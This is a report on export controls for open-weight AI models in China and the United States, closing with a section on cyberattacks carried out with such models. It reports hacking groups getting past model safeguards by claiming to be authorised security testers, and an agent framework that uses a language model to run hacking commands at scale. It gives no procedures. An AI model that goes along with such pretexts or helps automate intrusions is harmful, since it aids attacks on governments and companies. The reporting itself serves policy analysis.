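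The small model Alibaba released openly in December partly makes up for this. ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that it accepts images as well as text, handles a million tokens of context and, in compressed form, can run on a single graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence has none of the revenue limits attached to Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba says it beats Qwen3.8-27B on most tests and matches the larger Qwen3.8-Flash in some abilities. Those are good results for its size, but both of those models are from the middle of the previous generation and are much weaker than either Max model.

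Anyone willing to leave the Qwen family loses much less. In Alibaba's own table, Kimi K3.1 Pro never trails Qwen4-Max by more than about 7 points, and it leads by almost 19 on Terminal-Bench. The closure was therefore only a small setback for open models as a whole, largely because Moonshot had published a strong model twelve days earlier.

Alibaba's open models have also caught up with its closed ones fairly quickly. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, the Qwen team described the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as comparable with Qwen3-Max, which was about five months older. In August the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, which was at most a few months old. At that pace an open Qwen model would match Qwen4-Max by about April 2027, provided Alibaba keeps releasing the weights of models that are good enough.

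## China's draft export controls on large models

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed requiring developers to get an export licence before publishing the weights of a very large or top-ranked model. Meta and Alibaba kept their flagship models closed by choice, but the draft rule, known as Announcement 48, could take part of that decision away from Chinese developers. The Ministry of Commerce has promised to grant the licences automatically for open-source releases, so the effect on open models depends mostly on how officials keep that promise.

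### How AI models reached the export catalogue

China has had a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. According to a July 2025 Ministry of Commerce statement, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export anything else freely once they register the contract. Before 2026 the ministry had revised the list four times, most recently to add methods of making battery cathode materials. ChinaTalk describes the recent entries, which also cover rare earths and magnets, as technologies that give China leverage because it dominates their production.

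China had already applied other controls to AI companies. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Chinese authorities forced a reversal after a security review. ChinaTalk explains that under the draft, a similar takeover would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad beforehand.

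Reuters reported ministry meetings on the subject in July 2026. The Ministry of Commerce says it had research institutes and industry bodies assess the plan and heard from the main companies before publishing the draft. Announcement 48 then proposed adding 40 items to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

In its question-and-answer statement of 16 October, the ministry says the AI entries are meant to keep dangerous technology, such as AI that writes malicious code by itself, away from people who might attack sensitive systems. It says they are also meant to encourage open-source development and sharing. The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country, although AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the revision as part of China's competition with Washington.

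Outside commentators put more emphasis on protecting Chinese technology. ChinaTalk sees the entry on large models as mainly intended to protect intellectual property, and cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping tied such protection to national security. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that China now has technologies others want and is building a counterweight to American chip controls. Under either reading, open-weight releases could continue, since the draft would also restrict the export of much of the know-how that open-weight developers already keep private.

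### Which models the draft covers

Of the 23 AI entries, 6 are on the proposed prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, says the prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents used inside such systems, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

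The entry that matters most for open weights is on the restricted list. It applies to a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

A developer would need a licence to export such a model's weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and architecture design, as well as the methods used to speed up its training and operation.

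The ranking test is by far the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none of them. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls a model receives worldwide, and the list is open-ended. Rankings often disagree, so a good model could easily be in the top ten somewhere, and a cheap and popular one might qualify on usage alone. But because the test applies at the time of export, a developer could sometimes avoid it by waiting until newer models had pushed its own out of the top ten. That would give developers another reason to delay releases, and such delays already keep some of the best weights private for weeks or months.

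On Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading of the draft, models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal class than core data, fall under a separate entry from the three tests, and a model can fall under either entry without meeting the other. A small model trained on important data would need a licence, and so would a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on none. Summaries of the draft can make the two entries look like one. Akin, for instance, lists models trained on important data in the same bullet point as the three tests.

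The important-data entry has two exceptions of its own. One applies if the data is lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and does not substantially improve research into core technologies in its field, the developer takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. Neither exempts a model that meets any of the three tests for size, compute or ranking.

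### Models above the parameter line

In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in Epoch AI's data: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and its open base model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have each launched another model above that threshold since then. The table applies the parameter test to models covered earlier and shows how the draft would treat their weights if adopted unchanged.

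| Model | Total parameters | Weights on 4 December | Treatment of the weights under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | Public | Outside the controls because already public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | Public | Outside the controls because already public |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74T | Promised | Licence needed to publish |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4T | Public, text-only edition | Outside the controls because already public |
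| Qwen4-Max | 2.4T | Closed | Licence needed to publish |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7T | Public | Below the line and already public |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1T | Public | Below the line and already public |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | Public | Below the line and already public |

People could therefore keep using today's open models under the draft. It would affect the next generation, and ChinaTalk expects the next large models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters too. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just under that size. But a model good enough to lead the open models would probably still meet the ranking test.

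The compute test is much further away. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's October estimate, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, a figure that also appeared in an American export rule since withdrawn. Mixture-of-experts models stay below it easily because of their low active counts. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after

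10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5.

How soon Chinese developers will get there depends on how fast the compute used in their largest training runs grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year, it will grow fivefold in ln 5 ÷ ln *g* years.

| Yearly growth in the largest Chinese runs | Years from October 2026 | Threshold reached |
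|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 | Early 2029 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | 1.2 | Late 2027 |
| 5 times | 1.0 | October 2027 |

Chinese developers are short of computing power, which makes the slower rates more plausible. The starting figure is also uncertain. If the largest run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, tripling every year would bring the date forward from spring 2028 to late 2027. Either way, for at least the next year, the parameter and ranking tests will probably determine which models need a licence.

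The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops and remove entries that are no longer advanced. If the threshold stayed at 2 trillion parameters, it would cover more and more ordinary models.

### What counts as an export

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology leaves China, so the same model can fall inside or outside the controls depending on how foreigners access it.

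| How a controlled model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, automatic approval possible |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence needed |
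| As weights published openly | Licence needed, automatic approval promised |

Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a guide for deal-makers, describes this as separating capabilities such as model weights from the products built on them. On-device models are the hardest to classify. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry has not defined "lightweight", and warn companies not to assume that a compressed model qualifies just because it is marketed for personal devices. Most small open models would fall below the size limits, so the uncertainty matters mainly for compressed versions of flagship models.

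The draft controls exclude technology already in the public domain, whether through open-source release or academic papers. A new model isn't public until someone publishes it, so the exclusion covers copies of Kimi K3 but not the first upload of its successor. For that upload, the developer would have to rely on the automatic licence. Press reports often misread the exclusion as an exemption for open models.

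The draft's automatic licensing also has the odd effect, on paper, of making open publication easier than private licensing. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to deliver an unpublished model's weights to a single foreign bank, but could get automatic approval to publish the same weights worldwide. The bank could then use the public copy.

Publishing a model's weights would still be more trouble than selling access through an API. A company needs no export licence to serve foreign customers if its weights stay on servers in China, but it would have to deal with officials each time it published them. That burden is trivial if approval really is automatic, but it falls only on companies that give their models away, and Alibaba already has good commercial reasons not to do so.

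A developer could not use an automatic licence to publish a model on the prohibited list because, according to Akin, those licences are only for restricted technologies. The public-domain exclusion covers every AI entry, including the prohibited ones, but a developer could not lawfully make a prohibited model public. The entry on malicious code could therefore matter far more to open models than any size limit if officials applied it to general-purpose models that write dangerous code on request. Many capable models might not meet the entry's technical thresholds, and it is unclear whether officials intend it to cover only purpose-built attack tools or general-purpose models too.

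### Registration since 16 October

The licensing rules are still a proposal, but one part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on a Ministry of Commerce website. This also applies to exports already under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that introduced registration alongside a draft, and thinks the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

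A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. Publishing weights under an open licence seems to count as licensing for use abroad, since it gives foreigners permission to use the model. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which would fit a public upload. Companies judge for themselves whether the rule applies.

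The first sign of how this works in practice came on 22 October, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Registration only notifies the ministry of an export, although ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) calls it an approval. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration differs from the licence that restricted technology will need once the catalogue is final.

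ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which relays the broadcaster's report, does not name the models. MiniMax cannot have completed an open release of M4, since its weights were still unpublished in December. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time. It may have registered a smaller one because of the ranking test, registered some other listed technology, or registered as a precaution. If the broadcaster is right, two leading developers were able to register and publish within six days of the announcement. The report gives little indication of how officials would handle a licence application for a model well above the threshold.

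### Automatic clearance, slow licensing or refusal

The draft leaves open how officials would apply the final rule. They could clear open releases automatically, take weeks or months over each licence, or refuse licences for some models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these outcomes than for others.

The ministry has promised automatic clearance. Its statement uses the phrase 即报即出, meaning that an export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. The official newspaper Global Times also reports that exports would go ahead once registered. So far developers have behaved as if they believe this. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft came out, even though the model is 40% above the parameter threshold. If Moonshot followed the interim rule, the ministry knew about the release in advance and let it go ahead.

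China also has much to lose by closing its models. ChinaTalk argues that openness has won Chinese developers trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. The ministry promises extra export help for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and says it wants to help Global South countries build AI capacity. Officials would struggle to reconcile those plans with blocking the models that developers abroad already use.

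The ministry's statement does not define open source. If officials accepted only standard licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, models with revenue conditions like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not qualify for automatic approval. Chinese companies and media routinely call such models open source, so a strict definition seems unlikely, but developers cannot be sure until they see the final rules.

Licensing could take longer than the ministry suggests without any change of policy. The ministry hedged its promise, saying that exports will "basically" go ahead once reported. Akin notes that the ministry has not published full details of the simplified procedure, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the proposed exceptions as already in force.

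Safety checks are a likely source of delay. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. If officials made these standards a condition of the automatic licence, a release could take as long as the review. The developers of M4 and GLM-5.4 are already withholding the weights until they finish their own safety work, and outsiders would find it hard to tell an official delay from a voluntary one.

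Slow approval would also give China something to bargain with. If HK01 is right that the catalogue is partly a counterweight to American chip controls, officials might value the power to hold up a release even if they rarely used it. But no public report shows them delaying an open model under the new rules, so for now the argument that licensing would be slow rests on what the draft would permit.

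There is even less evidence that officials would refuse to let developers publish their best models. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) expect exports of restricted technologies to continue under the rules. The Manus case shows that Chinese authorities will stop a foreign company from taking over an AI developer, but an open release leaves the company, its staff and its unpublished methods in China.

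Refusing to let a model be exported would also hurt Chinese users. A developer could hardly publish a model openly in China without foreigners downloading it, so it would have to limit downloads to verified domestic users or withhold the model from everyone, including the Chinese companies that host and adapt it. This seems a strong reason for officials to block exports only of models that seriously worry them.

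The draft controls are most likely to restrict models with strong hacking abilities. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba may have had their own reasons for reducing these abilities, since American developers have been restricting their most cyber-capable systems for months. But as long as Chinese developers remove these abilities before release, officials may never have to refuse a licence. The rule would then make open models weaker at certain tasks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro already is, but developers would still release the weights on schedule.

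Automatic clearance is the most likely outcome for ordinary open releases, at least at first. It fits the ministry's stated policy and the few releases so far, and the alternatives depend mostly on powers that officials have not used. This could change, because the same draft would let officials slow or stop releases later without a new law.

### Since the comment period closed

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and there is no sign that the ministries have issued a final catalogue. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the scope of both the controlled technologies and the registration duty remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes a consultation draft. These dates are only a rough guide to how current the information is, because law firms sometimes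 post articles weeks after writing them. For example, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis is dated 17 November but covers documents published up to 17 October.

Registration remains the only new duty until a final version appears, and Chinese developers have kept releasing model weights. Tencent released those of Hy4 on 20 November and Alibaba those of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Both models are far below the parameter threshold, so their release is weak evidence of how officials treat the largest models. MiniMax's M4 would be more informative. If MiniMax publishes the weights as promised, M4 will be the second model above 2 trillion parameters released openly since the draft, after Kimi K3.1 Pro.

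## United States export controls on model weights

No American export rule currently stops a company from publishing a model's weights. The Biden administration wrote detailed controls on weights in January 2025 but exempted published weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two closed Anthropic models, then withdrew the order after eighteen days. A control on open releases would have to get past an exemption for published technology and, very likely, a free-speech lawsuit. It would also mainly affect American developers, although the strongest open models come from China.

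### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. It noted that companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral published models, though not always their most advanced ones. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

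The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also placed no controls on open models in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. Much of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Exporting such weights to many countries would have required authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, but it did not cover exports to countries under an arms embargo.

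BIS tied the threshold to the best open model. A closed model above 10²⁶ still escaped the control if it had taken less compute to train than the most advanced published model:

control threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ FLOP and the training compute of the most advanced open model

If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, closed models trained with less compute would have become exempt from the export controls. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as allowing the scale to "float upwards". Restricting exports of a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model.

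Compute was a crude way to make that comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to leading closed models on some tests, but it would probably not have raised the threshold above 10²⁶, because Chinese training runs still use much less compute than that.

Closed models built on open ones had a separate compute limit. According to the National Law Review, it was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The second figure would have applied only once an open model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

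The Biden administration stated in a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule did not inhibit open publication. BIS included a similar exemption in its security guidelines for approved data centres, which appear in AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). On paper, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights openly, much as China's draft would make open publication easier than private delivery.

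The controls on model weights were never applied in practice. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to prepare, so they would have had to comply with most of the rule from mid-May 2025. That month, Commerce announced it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement.

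### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

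On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the whole directive four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

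Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce often sends similar letters about chip exports, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

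The directive was especially open to challenge because it treated access as an export, although users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS authority over such access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

A download would avoid this problem, because the person abroad receives the weights themselves, which BIS had already treated as controllable under 4E091. Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal basis for stopping a company from sending unpublished weights to a foreign customer. Open publication is harder to restrict, because Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the export regulations, and published technology generally is not.

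### The exemption for published technology

The regulations exclude technology and software that are publicly available without restrictions on further distribution, such as material posted on a public website. The usual reading is that the posting itself takes the material outside the rules, so a developer needs no licence for the first upload. China's draft would require a licence for that upload.

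Some open-weight models may not clearly qualify for the American exemption for published weights. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, for example, stops larger firms from selling access without a separate agreement. The weights probably still count as published, because the licence limits a commercial use and not copying in general. A model's weights might not count as published if the developer had to approve each person before allowing a download.

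The exemption is also fairly easy to change, because BIS wrote it. BIS already controls some encryption software and some files for 3D-printing guns even after people post them online, and it could add dangerous model weights in the same way. Commerce might argue that section 4817, as an act of Congress, allows an interim control before BIS amends its regulations. That argument is untested, and letters imposing controls on single companies would be harder to defend than a published rule.

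Commerce could restrict Fable 5 after launch because Anthropic still controlled access to it, but a letter sent the day after an open release would achieve very little. Officials would need to examine the model before its release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the administration has a voluntary framework for such reviews but told AI companies in August that open-weight models were exempt, though it might extend the framework to them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models.

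### The free-speech argument

A control on publication could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required licences to post encryption code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

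Open-weight developers could argue that the same protection covers weights, because researchers publish them so others can study and build on their work. The government's best reply is that weights are not much like source code. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Researchers do learn from weights, but they do so by running and probing them, which makes weights look more like a machine than a text.

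Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. The *Junger* court accepted that code's practical function can justify regulation when the public interest is strong enough and the restriction is not too broad. The government could have a strong argument for restricting a model that can break into computer systems. But a limit based on compute would also cover large models with no unusual hacking ability, so a control based on test results would probably be easier to defend. Courts have not settled the question for weights.

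Legal protection matters less if developers choose not to use it. Anthropic switched off its models the day it announced the order, and a customer, not Anthropic, filed the lawsuit Mayer Brown describes. On 26 June, another AI developer limited its new models to a small group of partners simply because the government asked.

### Who would have to comply

A licence requirement for publishing weights would bind American developers such as Meta and Thinking Machines, but Moonshot and DeepSeek publish from China and would have little reason to apply for a licence. Under the Diffusion rule, Commerce claimed authority over weights above the rule's threshold if they were produced in foreign data centres with chips subject to American controls. A new rule could extend that claim to publication, but Commerce would struggle to enforce it against a company with few assets in the United States.

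On the November Artificial Analysis list, which does not include Meta's Muse Spark Open, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores far above the best American open model, Inkling 2 Small. Stopping American releases would therefore do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public as long as Chinese developers published stronger models.

The United States could control the publication of model weights and also limit domestic use of Chinese models. The table is based on the assumptions that those limits cover private firms and that Chinese developers keep publishing.

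| American policy | Best open models American firms could use | Best open models elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | Chinese | Chinese |
| Licences for publication | Chinese | Chinese |
| Limits on Chinese models | American or European | Chinese |
| Both | European, licensed American or older American | Chinese |

With both policies in place, American firms would lose the most, and an attacker abroad could still download the best Chinese model. Domestic limits might reduce dependence on Chinese technology, but they would not stop dangerous weights from spreading.

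### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

The main federal order of 2026 concerns only DeepSeek's technology and only government work. The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies on 24 July to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but did not publish the order until October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must look for such products in their government work and report any within three business days of finding them, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Private use remains legal, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

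The department's reasons apply better to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. It worried that the company stores data in China and could pass users' prompts to the authorities, but an agency that ran the weights on its own computers would not send its prompts to DeepSeek. The department also warned that the models might contain malware, but the research it cited had found security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports.

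Officials have considered going much further. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* describes a possible order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures. Few hosts could give that guarantee for weights they had not trained. Because the largest open models need very expensive hardware, such an order could put them out of reach of many American firms without banning downloads. Officials also discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The list would be a less direct tool because it mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it.

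The administration backed away from sanctions and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers after technology companies objected, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By November it was considering a milder plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

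| Measure | Whom it would affect | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Order against DeepSeek | Civilian agencies and their contractors | In force |
| Sanctions and a cloud ban | Chinese developers and American hosts | Set aside in August |
| Disclosure requirement | American firms using Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Wider ban on Chinese models | Federal systems, contractors and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairmen in November |
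| Bill to promote American open models | Users of American and Chinese open models | Advanced in Congress in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers and distributors of certain advanced models | In committee |

The wider ban comes from a seven-month investigation by the two chairmen. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at the companies they examined. They also concluded that the United States lacks open models that match Chinese ones on price and performance, which is partly why a ban on private use would be costly. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the September bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

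The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only measure in the table that could directly restrict American open releases. It would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute the advanced models it covers, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). If "distribute" includes hosting, the bill could also stop American sites from offering Chinese weights.

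Chip controls had more visible support in Congress at the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the House leaders of both parties favoured adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Chinese developers could still publish their models under such a law, but would have less computing power to train the next ones.

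## Cyberattacks carried out with open-weight models

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. An incident like this could persuade a government to restrict open releases, or a developer to stop them. No leading developer is known to have stopped publishing weights because of an attack. However, DeepSeek later made its releases depend on capability thresholds, and other Chinese developers now publish models with weaker hacking abilities.

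### The Vapor Panda campaign

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the attacks to a group that the company has followed since 2021 but had never seen use AI tools to break into systems. The attacks began on 17 October, and a single control server directed them over 11 days. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the list of targets, which includes foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and finance.

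It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside the systems of nine organisations. But The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets, or 70%, had been breached. That figure includes break-ins in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the most serious cases were extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

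The hackers connected the model to ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and splits the work among several AI agents. A human operator chose the targets and goals, and the model selected the commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The operator also gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand typically ran up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500.

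DeepSeek's model therefore seems mostly to have helped a few people work faster and attack many more organisations at once. There is little sign that they broke into systems that skilled hackers could not have entered without AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft investigated other attacks that used ARTEX and found that the program relies on existing techniques and by default does little to hide its activity.

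Working this way uses a lot of text. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,100 at Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max and $5,600 at Meta's price for Muse Wonder, before any discount for repeated text. A spy agency could easily pay either amount, but the difference would matter to a criminal attacking hundreds of companies.

CrowdStrike could tell which model the group used because the control server sometimes exposed the attackers' files, including transcripts of the agents' work. Researchers uncovered several other AI-assisted campaigns this year through similar mistakes, so public reports probably overrepresent careless attackers. The reports may also undercount open models, because the developer of a closed model can search its logs for abuse, but when hackers run an open model on their own computers, only they have the logs.

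CrowdStrike could not identify a second commercial model that the group used alongside DeepSeek's. It is also unclear from press accounts whether the group ran downloaded DeepSeek weights or paid for an online service. If the group used a service, the attacks did not depend on open weights, and the provider could have closed the account.

### Why attackers choose DeepSeek, and when they choose closed models

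The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers. Its alert of 13 November, described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attributes this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as security testing. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, gave similar reasons in August and added that hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek's models. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it considered too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

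Customisation is the only advantage for attackers that clearly depends on open weights. A cheap online model with weak safeguards would offer the others. Attackers also don't necessarily want the best open model, so a developer that stopped releasing its best models but kept publishing small ones might barely inconvenience them.

Closed models have helped attackers too. CrowdStrike examined four groups whose targets between May and August included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek's models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). In CrowdStrike's data for 2025, reported by SecurityBrief Asia, users of criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT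 6.5 times as often as any other model, though mentions are weak evidence of use.

Some of the evidence that hackers use closed models is less direct than it seems. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes hackers dividing their work between Claude Code and DeepSeek. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for running coding agents, and the investigators quoted in the article identify DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model. The hackers may therefore have used Anthropic's software without relying on a Claude model for the attack itself.

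Closed models clearly can help with serious attacks, which supports the counter-argument, but opening a model may still add risk. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get past their safeguards.

### Releases with weaker hacking abilities

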